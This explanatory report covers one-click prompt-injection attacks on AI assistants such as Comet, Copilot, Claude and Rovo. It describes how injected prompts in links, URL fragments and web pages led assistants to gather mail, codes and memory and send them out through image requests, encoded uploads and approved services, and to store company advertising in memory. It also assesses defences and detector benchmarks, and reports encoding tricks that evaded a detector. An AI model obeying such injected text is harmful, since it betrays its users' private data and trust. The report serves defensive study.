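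The researchers instructed Copilot to find an email and write its title into the address of an image, so that the browser would send out the title when it requested the image. Microsoft's software converted image code in Copilot's answers into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser tried to load the image before then, while the answer was still appearing on the screen.

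The website's content security policy, which tells the browser where it may load material from, blocked images from the attacker's server but allowed them from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing can search for pictures similar to one at a given address, and its servers fetch that picture to do so. The researchers had the browser send Bing the address of a picture on their server, with the email's title included in that address. The browser contacted only Bing, and when Bing requested the picture, the researchers' server received the title.

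A stolen title reveals much less than the mailbox LayerX says it copied, but it can still be valuable. The title in Taler's example contains a security code, which an attacker might use to log in to another service before the code expires.

Microsoft assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June, according to The Next Web. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* reports that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers. Varonis doesn't say when it reported the flaw, so it is again unknown how long the fix took.

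### Parameters that users did not know about

The CoSnitch attack on Copilot Personal is the closest of these cases to CometJacking because it also combined connectors, base64 and a single click. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the `q` parameter only filled the text box, and a second, undocumented parameter made the prompt run at once. Like Perplexity's `collection` parameter, this second parameter changed the effect of a link in a way ordinary users had no reason to expect.

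The researchers found the parameter by asking Copilot why a link couldn't run a prompt by itself, then responding to each refusal with another question. Copilot named the parameter while explaining how Microsoft had disabled it. The prompt ran when the researchers built the link as described, so Copilot had not invented the parameter, as language models often do with details about their own software.

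An attacker could then use any account the victim had connected, such as Gmail, Google Drive or Google Calendar. In one test, Copilot retrieved the full text of an email containing a password. Copilot sent data out by placing it in a web address and opening that address as if to summarise the page. The prompt Varonis published for the complete attack took only the email address of the latest sender, so it doesn't show how much mail could leave this way. Base64 encoding lengthens the data, although Varonis says it compresses it. The added length is more of a problem in a web address than in CometJacking's POST request.

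Varonis also showed that a web page could write instructions into Copilot's memory when the user asked for a summary of the page. The instructions would remain until the user deleted them, even after a password change.

Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* speculates that Microsoft told Copilot not to explain its safeguards. Such an instruction would have made the parameter harder to discover but would not have stopped a link that already used it. According to Waxell's *CoSnitch Copilot Flaw* (2026), Microsoft told Dark Reading that the flaw did not affect enterprise customers. Waxell accepts this but points out that people forward work email to personal accounts and keep work documents in them.

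In the same month, Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) described a similar link for Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's workplace software. Rovo's links normally contain an identifier for the user's organisation. If an attacker left it blank, Atlassian supplied the victim's default organisation, so the same link could work on people at different companies. Rovo could read data from Atlassian's products and connected services such as Slack and Google Workspace, and its built-in research agent could send data to outside websites. Varonis usually needed no trick to get past Rovo's safeguards.

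Atlassian fixed the flaw, which Varonis had submitted through Bugcrowd, but the fix did not prevent other attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that another security company, PromptArmor, used instructions in an uploaded file to make Rovo gather internal data and send it out, even with web search switched off.

### Text after the # sign

A web address can end with a # sign followed by more text, called a fragment, which usually identifies a place within a page. If an address ends in `#history`, the browser loads the page and scrolls to the section with that label. The browser has to send a query string to the server, but web standards have it keep the fragment, because the server sends the same page with or without it. F5, a network security company, notes that server-side security tools therefore don't see the fragment.

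In November 2025, the network security company Cato Networks published *HashJack* (Simonovich, 2025), its research on using fragments to attack AI browsers. The browsers gave their assistants the full address of the open page, including the fragment, and the assistants could treat instructions in the fragment as part of their task. An attacker could add a fragment to the address of any genuine website without altering the site, whereas CometJacking needed a link to Perplexity. But the HashJack attack did not start until the user asked the assistant a question.

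Comet was the only browser in the tests that sent data to an attacker by itself. When the user asked about a loan on a mock bank page, Comet opened the attacker's address in the background. The instructions in the fragment were to send the user's name, account number, transactions, email address and phone number. Microsoft's Copilot in Edge and Google's Gemini in Chrome showed false information or dangerous links but did not send data. Edge asked for confirmation before it opened a link, and Chrome often replaced links with Google searches. The same prompts failed in OpenAI's Atlas browser and in Claude's extension for Chrome.

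Simonovich writes that fragments never leave the browser, but that can't be quite right for Comet. Its conversations run on Perplexity's servers, so the fragment must have been sent there when the assistant received the address. Perplexity could therefore have seen the fragment, although the bank would not have.

Simonovich's record of Perplexity's response is more detailed than anything LayerX published about its own reports.

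| Date in 2025 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 30 July | Simonovich reports HashJack to Perplexity |
| 14 August | He opens a case on Bugcrowd, having failed to reach the company |
| 19 August | Bugcrowd closes the case as Not Applicable, finding no security impact |
| 21 August | He supplies more scenarios, and Bugcrowd reopens the case and marks it reproducible |
| 10 October | Perplexity admits mishandling the case, which now has the rating P1, or critical |
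| 27 October | Perplexity reports a fix, with testing incomplete |
| 18 November | Perplexity applies its final fix |

The final fix came 111 days after the first report. The record also helps explain how Perplexity handled LayerX's reports. Perplexity was using Bugcrowd in August 2025, so those reports probably went there too. The HashJack reviewer used "Not Applicable" more broadly than Bugcrowd defines it, for a finding with no apparent impact. The label on LayerX's reports probably meant the same thing, since Perplexity's reply also denied any impact.

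Press coverage of CometJacking may have prompted Perplexity to go back through its rejected reports, though the company hasn't said so publicly. Perplexity spoke to TIME about CometJacking for an article on 7 October, raised the severity of ActiveFence's rejected report on 9 October and returned to HashJack a day later.

### Businesses that plant recommendations

The thefts described so far were demonstrations by security companies. Varonis found no sign that anyone had exploited CoSnitch, ThaiCERT knew of no active exploitation of SearchLeak, and Malwarebytes' *“Reprompt” attack lets attackers steal data from Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reported no evidence of real attacks using Reprompt. But businesses have used prefilled-prompt links on the public for promotion.

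Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button*, published in February 2026, examined AI-related web addresses in email traffic over 60 days. It found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, meant to make an assistant remember a company favourably. The companies had put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and share links. A user who clicked one would get the summary, but the prompt also instructed the assistant to treat the company as a trusted source in future conversations. The most aggressive prompts were written to store whole paragraphs of advertising in the assistant's memory.

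All the prompts came from real businesses, including a security vendor, and Microsoft found no criminals among the senders. Free software generates the buttons, and its makers promote it as a way to get AI assistants to cite websites more often.

The user's private data stays in their account in this scheme. The harm comes later, if the assistant recommends a company because of a stored advertisement and the user mistakes the recommendation for independent advice. Several of the prompts promoted health or financial sites, where biased advice could be especially harmful.

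Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't say how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the instruction. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour in Copilot. The count of companies is probably too low, because a review of email traffic misses buttons that appear only on websites. The study is good evidence that businesses put instructions in links without making them clear to users, but it doesn't show that anyone has used such a link to steal mail.

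### How vendors classify the flaw

The table covers the demonstrated attacks, with CometJacking for comparison. Its last column counts from the first report to the vendor's final known fix.

| Attack | Data in reach | How data left | Vendor's response | Time to fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenable's link, ChatGPT | Not specified | No theft shown | Fixed after an incomplete first attempt | 87 days |
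| CometJacking, Comet | Email, calendar, memory | POST request from a Python program | Not Applicable, then a claimed patch | At most 41 days, if the claim is true |
| HashJack, Comet | Page and account details | Web address opened in the background | Not Applicable, then critical | 111 days |
| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | Profile, recent files, past conversations | Web addresses opened by Copilot | Patched | 135 days |
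| Claudy Day, Claude.ai | Past conversations, memory | Upload to the attacker's Anthropic account | Hidden text fixed first | Unknown |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email, calendar, company files | Image request through Bing | Critical, patched | Unknown |
| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | Connected accounts, memory | Web address opened by Copilot | Patched | About 8 months |
| RovoBlast, Rovo | Atlassian data, connected services | Built-in research agent | Fixed | Unknown |

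Vendors don't agree on what kind of flaw this is. Microsoft described SearchLeak as command injection, a long-established category in which software executes an outsider's text as a command. Google closed the HashJack report as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)" with low severity, and did not respond to Hurley's request for comment for *‘HashJack’ demo hides malicious instructions in URL*. Perplexity eventually treated HashJack as critical.

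Google and Perplexity had some reason to rate HashJack differently, since Gemini only displayed text in the tests while Comet sent data to the attacker. A vendor that judges an injection by its consequences will rate it as more severe in a more capable assistant. But Microsoft fixed HashJack in Copilot in Edge 68 days after the report, even though Copilot, like Gemini, didn't send data.

Even a single vendor's ratings can be hard to interpret. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical on its own severity scale but gave it only 6.5 out of 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) attributes the gap between the two scores to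 Microsoft counting the click as user interaction, which the database did not. Counting the click is more accurate, and would be for CometJacking too.

The vendors' changes suggest that they regard prompts in links as a legitimate feature. OpenAI restricted auto-submit and Anthropic dealt with the invisible text, but Microsoft's February study still lists ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Perplexity among the assistants that accept such links. Keeping the feature means that each vendor has to find every way a link can run a prompt or an assistant can send data out. Microsoft had to patch Copilot Personal twice within eight months, and it already had Varonis's report of the second flaw, CoSnitch, when it released the patch for the first, Reprompt.

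These cases probably make vendors look more receptive than they are. Varonis found four of the eight, and all the finders are security companies, which gain publicity when a large vendor accepts and fixes a flaw they reported. If a vendor closed a researcher's report as Not Applicable, the researcher may have given up, and that case would not appear in the table.

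## What blocks the attack at each step

For CometJacking to succeed, the prompt in the link had to run, the assistant had to read private data, and the data had to reach the attacker's server. Perplexity could have blocked the attack at any of these steps. It hasn't said what its patch changed, so Comet may already include some of the measures described here.

### Making the prompt wait

The browser can block the attack earliest by putting a link's prompt in the text box and waiting for the user to press enter. Someone who expected a shared document would then see an instruction to encode their email, and could close the tab before the prompt ran. This adds one keystroke per link.

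This check fails if the user presses enter without reading the prompt or can't see all of it. An attacker could begin with an ordinary question and put the instructions far enough below it that they fall outside the visible part of the input box. In the Claudy Day attack on Claude, the box didn't display the hidden instructions at all. The box should show everything the model will receive, with a notice that the text came from a link.

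Waiting every time would annoy people who type questions in the address bar, because they have already pressed enter once. Perplexity would want to run their questions immediately and hold back only the prompts from links. Comet seems not to have made this distinction. Olejnik, a security researcher, writes that it treated the click "as if the user had typed that instruction". (He puts the instruction in the `q` parameter, not in `collection`.)

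### What the Sec-Fetch-Site header can distinguish

Browsers send servers some information about where a request came from in headers, which are short labelled lines attached to each request. W3C's *Fetch Metadata Request Headers* (2025), a draft web standard, defines the `Sec-Fetch-Site` header, which current versions of Chrome, Firefox and Safari support. Its value is `cross-site` if another website caused the request, and `same-origin` or `same-site` if the request came from the same website or a closely related address. The value is `none` if no website caused the request, and MDN's *Fetch metadata*, a guide for web developers, gives typed addresses and bookmarks as examples.

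| How the user reaches the Perplexity address | `Sec-Fetch-Site` | Did the user write the prompt? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Types a question in the address bar | `none` | Yes |
| Clicks a link on another website, including webmail | `cross-site` | No |
| Clicks a link to a website that redirects to Perplexity | `cross-site` | No |
| Clicks a link in a separate mail program | Probably `none` in Comet | No |
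| Pastes a short link that redirects to Perplexity | `none`, if the browser follows W3C's suggestion | No |

When a user types a question, Comet builds the search link itself and requests it with the `Sec-Fetch-Site` header set to `none`, so Perplexity's server can run the prompt at once. When the user clicks a link on another site, the server receives `cross-site` and can leave the prompt in the text box. An attacker can't avoid the `cross-site` value by redirecting the browser through several sites, because the browser checks every address in the chain. A script on the attacker's page can't change the value either, because browsers don't let scripts set headers whose names begin with `Sec-`.

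A link clicked in a mail program such as Outlook is harder to classify. The program passes the address to the operating system, which opens the browser, so no website caused the request, but the user didn't type the address either. W3C tells browsers to send `none` for requests "explicitly caused by a user's interaction" and admits that this phrase is poorly defined. In a discussion on Mozilla's bug tracker, one participant called the standard unclear on this point and warned against copying Chrome, which evidently sent `none`. The participant also asked why a site that blocked a request from an ordinary web link would accept one from outside the browser. Comet is built on the same base code as Chrome and probably sends `none` too, which would make an emailed link look like a typed question.

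The header could therefore have stopped CometJacking links on websites and in webmail, but probably not links in a desktop mail program. Perplexity could block those too because it makes both the browser and the server. Comet can tell whether an address came from its own address bar or from another program. It could attach a secret, single-use token to typed questions, and the server could automatically submit only those questions. A link without a token would open and wait for the user to press enter, so "Summarize with AI" buttons would still work. People who use Perplexity from another browser would have no token, so Perplexity would have to rely on the header for them or make them press enter twice.

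### Limiting what a link's prompt can read

If the prompt runs anyway, Perplexity can still keep it from reaching private data. The server would record that the conversation began with a link. Whenever the assistant tried to use memory or a connector, the software that runs its tools would check this record and block the request until the user confirmed it.

The record has to be kept outside the text that the model reads, such as on Perplexity's server, where no wording in a prompt could alter it. An attacker can forge anything in the text itself. In the Trail of Bits audit, for example, the testers forged a user request stating that the assistant was "authorized and authenticated" to share personal information with their site.

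Researchers have built general versions of this idea. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Perplexity and Purdue University, cites a system called FIDES that uses information-flow control. In this method, labels follow data through a program and determine what the program may do with it. The paper's own design labels the assistant's tools as sources of untrusted content if they return web pages, emails, calendar events or files, but generally not if they only compute something. Perplexity could treat prompts from links as another untrusted source.

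The label must stay on the conversation for as long as the attacker's text is in it, even if the user adds a question. A link's prompt must also not be able to write to memory. Otherwise it could store an instruction that the assistant might follow the next day, in a conversation that the user started and that has full access.

Most users would hardly notice the restriction, because a question about the weather or a request to summarise an article doesn't need their mailbox. Someone who had made a shortcut for "what is on my calendar today?" would have to confirm each time. The confirmation is the weak point, because people get used to approving requests, and an attacker could give the link a cover story that made a request to read the calendar seem reasonable. Perplexity's software should write the confirmation message itself, because a model that has just read the attacker's text might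 describe the request in the attacker's terms. The message should name the link, the account and any outside address.

The restriction also has to cover websites where the user is logged in, since the assistant can open Gmail without the connector.

### Restricting where data can go

The last chance to stop the attack is when the data leaves. Perplexity's exfiltration check inspected the content, which the attack disguised with base64. If the sandbox that runs the assistant's Python code can connect only to approved addresses, it will block a POST request to the attacker's server even if the data is encoded or encrypted.

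For code, the restriction costs users little. A program that adds up expenses or draws a chart doesn't need an internet connection.

Restricting the browser is harder, because people use it to visit unfamiliar sites and a web address can carry data. In another exploit, Trail of Bits testers made a page that presented its text as three fragments, which the assistant had to fetch and put into a further web address. The link to the first fragment redirected to Gmail, so when the assistant opened the final address, it sent the user's mail to the testers. A list of approved sites would have prevented this, but also kept the assistant from browsing freely.

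One compromise is to restrict the assistant only after it has read something private. It could open any site until it looked in the mailbox, and after that only sites the user had named. Zhang and colleagues mention a related measure in OpenAI's GPT-5, which prevents live connections after the model has used a tool. The drawback is that a user who asks the assistant to read a dinner invitation and look up the restaurant might have to approve the second step.

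Restricting where an assistant can send data fails when an approved service passes the data on, as Anthropic's file storage and Microsoft's Bing did in the attacks on Claude and Copilot. The user's own accounts can also pass data on, because the Gmail and calendar connector has permission to send mail. An assistant that couldn't reach the attacker's server could still email the data to the attacker or put it in a calendar invitation. Perplexity would therefore have to restrict message recipients as well as web addresses.

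### Why removing one condition is enough

In June 2025, the programmer Simon Willison used the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together expose an AI agent's user to data theft: the agent has access to private data, it reads untrusted content, and it can send data out. In CometJacking, the private data was the user's mail and calendar, the untrusted content was the prompt in the link, and the data was sent out through the POST request.

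The theft fails if any one of these is missing. An assistant with no access to mail, calendar or memory might follow the link's instructions, but it would have no private data to send. If the link's prompt never reaches the model, the attacker can't instruct the assistant. If the assistant can't send anything out, it might still collect and encode the mail, but the result would stay in the user's own conversation.

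None of this requires software to recognise an attack. *Building Browser Agents* argues that defences based on detection usually make a successful attack less likely without eliminating any class of attack, and that even a very small failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or banking. Schneier writes that there are infinitely many prompt injections, with "no way to block them as a class". Removing one of Willison's conditions prevents injections from stealing data, although it doesn't block the injections themselves.

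The condition has to be removed completely, which is difficult when the browser has several ways to reach a mailbox and several ways to send data. The rule also covers only data theft, so an assistant that can't send data out could still follow an attacker's instructions to delete messages or give the user bad advice.

Perplexity can't permanently remove any of the three without losing much of Comet's appeal, which is an assistant that can use personal data and act on the web. But it can remove one temporarily, for example by blocking access to private data in conversations that begin with a link.

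### The audit before launch

Trail of Bits tested Comet in April 2025, three months before launch, and found four techniques that worked on the assistant: instructions on how to summarise a page, fake security checks, fake system messages and fake messages from the user. The testers combined these into five exploits that each took the user's email from Gmail.

In one exploit, a page with a fake CAPTCHA instructed the assistant to copy all the text from an "abuse detection page" for verification. That page redirected to Gmail. In another, the instructions cited a new safety policy that required the assistant to validate web pages before summarising them. The assistant submitted the Gmail text to the testers' "validator", which replied that the content was safe, with 98% confidence.

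All five attacks in Trail of Bits' published audit relied on a page summary, so the audit doesn't cover prompts in links. Some of the firm's advice would have helped anyway. It recommends giving an agent only the permissions it needs and assigning separate levels of trust to user input, the developer's instructions and outside content. But a company could follow the second recommendation and still misclassify a link's prompt as user input.

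Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, said the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Yet Brave reported its very similar attack 16 days after the launch. Perplexity may have blocked the particular exploits the testers demonstrated without fixing the underlying problem.

### The October 2025 account

In October 2025, Perplexity described its defences against prompt injection. Evoke Security (2025), a security vendor, summarises them as a series of layers. In one, Comet asks the user to confirm sensitive actions, such as sending an email, changing the calendar or placing an order. In another, it notifies the user when it detects something suspicious.

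Confirmation could protect against prompts from any source, including links, because it depends on what the assistant is about to do. But CometJacking read the mail and ran a program that sent the data out, and neither action is among the three in that list. Unless Perplexity also counts those actions as sensitive, the assistant would not have asked for confirmation. Even after this account, the AI Agent Index recorded no such request.

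A notification is only useful if it arrives in time, which it didn't in one of Zenity Labs' tests.

### BrowseSafe

In November 2025, Perplexity released BrowseSafe, a detector for injections in web content, and a benchmark for testing such detectors. The company called BrowseSafe "one layer in a broader defence approach", according to TechDefused.

When one of the assistant's tools returns outside content, BrowseSafe checks the raw text and ignores any AI-generated summary. It splits long pages into chunks, checks each separately, and blocks the page if any chunk is malicious. The assistant then receives a short notice instead of the page. The notice omits the details of the attack so they can't manipulate the assistant while it explains the danger to the user.

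Zhang and colleagues created 14,719 web pages for the benchmark, based on material that a browser agent with millions of users had read. About half contain an attack. Most also contain harmless decoys, such as hidden form fields, that resemble the places where attackers put instructions. They trained BrowseSafe on 11,039 of the pages and tested it on the other 3,680. The F1 score in the table combines the two percentages, and a perfect detector scores 1.

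| Detector | Attacks caught | Alarms that were correct | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseSafe | 84.1% | 97.8% | 0.904 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 80.1% | 93.5% | 0.863 |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 79.2% | 93.0% | 0.855 |
| Meta's PromptGuard-2, larger version | 22.1% | 98.3% | 0.360 |

BrowseSafe was the best of these and took less than a second per page, while Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds. BrowseSafe still missed about 16% of the attacks. If each miss were independent, an attacker who tried ten different attacks would have an 82% chance of getting at least one past it.

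BrowseSafe can also inconvenience users by blocking harmless pages. The researchers set it to wrongly flag about 1% of them. At that rate, an assistant that read 50 harmless pages for one task would have about a 40% chance of having at least one blocked. Real pages may be easier to classify than the benchmark's, which are full of decoys.

BrowseSafe's F1 score fell to 0.788 when the researchers tested it on attacks in parts of a page that it hadn't seen in training. Splitting the page into chunks creates another weakness. The United Nations University note on Comet warns of instructions that are spread over several parts of a page and form an attack only when combined. If those parts fall in different chunks, each may look harmless. Zhang and colleagues leave this problem to future research.

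BrowseSafe covers only text that attackers have placed in web content and excludes "user-initiated attacks", so it doesn't cover prompts like CometJacking's, which reach the assistant as the user's question. A detector that scans what the tools return would not examine such a prompt. The benchmark's "URL segment" attack type differs from CometJacking because the instruction is in the address of a link on a page the assistant is reading.

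BrowseSafe could help against a link that told the assistant to fetch further instructions from a web page, because it would scan that page. But LayerX's prompt already contained all its instructions. BrowseSafe would have scanned the victim's emails as the assistant collected them, but found nothing wrong with them.

### Attacks that adapt to the defence

Researchers at the security company Lasso tested BrowseSafe by disguising malicious prompts. Underhill (2026), in *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*, reports that about 36% got through within hours. Successful disguises included base32, Pig Latin and the NATO phonetic alphabet. The detector consistently caught hexadecimal. BrowseSafe checks text without decoding it first, and Perplexity's exfiltration check had the same flaw with outgoing data. Lasso tested the detector on its own, so the figure isn't a success rate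 for attacks on Comet, where the assistant would also have had to decode the instructions and obey them.

Perplexity's researchers and their colleagues published a much larger benchmark, *BrowseSafe++*, in October 2026. It contains 38,675 pairs of pages that differ only in whether an injection is present. Most of the injections come from real websites that a browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. A new detector trained on these pairs scored 0.983 on the pages' HTML code and wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages. On the same pages in Markdown, a simpler text format, it scored 0.933 and wrongly flagged 7.4% of clean pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best general-purpose model tested, scored about 0.915 and wrongly flagged around 14%.

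Only 17 of the 38,675 injections use an encoding as their method of attack, and two of those are in the test set. The high scores therefore don't show that the new detector would catch attacks disguised like Lasso's. Such attacks may be rare on real websites, or the researchers may have missed them by using an existing detector and a list of suspicious text patterns to find candidate pages. Like its predecessor, the benchmark covers text in web pages, not prompts in links.

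The researchers also tested what happens when an attacker keeps revising an injection. They gave seven AI models 1,024 tasks each and allowed up to 64 attempts per task. After each failure, one model analysed what had gone wrong and another rewrote the injection. The original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. With revision, the success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5, and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five models.

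These percentages are for models without a separate detector in front of them, so they don't measure how well a detector works when an attacker revises the attack. They also count an attack as successful if any of 64 attempts works. An attacker can make those attempts privately and send victims only the version that works.

Attacks that had to change something in an application succeeded less often than attacks that only had to change the model's answer. Against Sonnet 5, the first kind succeeded on 7.90% of tasks and the second on 40.57%. CometJacking had to make the assistant use its tools, so the lower figure may be the closer comparison. But these injections were in web pages and had to compete with the user's real request, whereas LayerX's prompt had no other request to compete with.

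A model can follow an injection even when it is able to recognise it as an attack. In nearly three quarters of cases where a model followed an injection, the same model identified it as an attack when asked separately. This is a reason to use a separate detector, which can block the text before the assistant starts work. The detector would have to check prompts from links as well as web pages.

### The block on local files

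After Zenity Labs' report, Perplexity blocked `file://` addresses in the browser's code, so an attacker can't bypass the block by giving the model instructions. The block has little effect on users, except those who want the assistant to open a local file this way.

This defence is the clearest example Perplexity has described of one that works whether the attacker's text arrives in a page, an invitation or a link. However, it protects only local files, so it would not have stopped CometJacking or Zenity's second attack, which targeted a password vault.

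A similar rule for CometJacking might block connectors in any conversation that began with a link. Perplexity has not said whether Comet has such a rule.

### What users and administrators can do

Users can close the route that LayerX describes by disconnecting Gmail and Google Calendar in Comet's settings, and they can also withdraw Perplexity's permission in their Google account. It is also sensible to log out of Gmail in Comet, switch off memory and delete what it has stored, because drafts and appointments may remain there. Users then lose the email and calendar help that may have been their reason for installing Comet. Someone who still wants the assistant for research can keep Comet for that and do their email and banking in another browser.

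Changing the default browser is less effective, unless the user also stays signed out of Perplexity in the other browser.

A user who sees Perplexity start an unexpected request should stop it and assume some data has already leaked. Changing the email password won't recover stolen messages. The user should find and replace any passwords, login codes and other secrets in the mail that the assistant could read.

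Administrators of Google Workspace, the business version of Gmail and Google's other services, can restrict which outside applications connect to employees' accounts. This protects all employees without relying on each one to change a setting. The restriction doesn't cover personal accounts or a mailbox that the assistant opens through the browser.

A company can also have its mail filter look for links to AI assistants that contain long prompts. The filter should examine every parameter, not just `collection`, and follow redirects. Security software in the browser has an advantage because it can inspect the final address just before the page opens. LayerX recommends tools that detect malicious prompts, but they would have to deal with the same false alarms and rewritten attacks as BrowseSafe.
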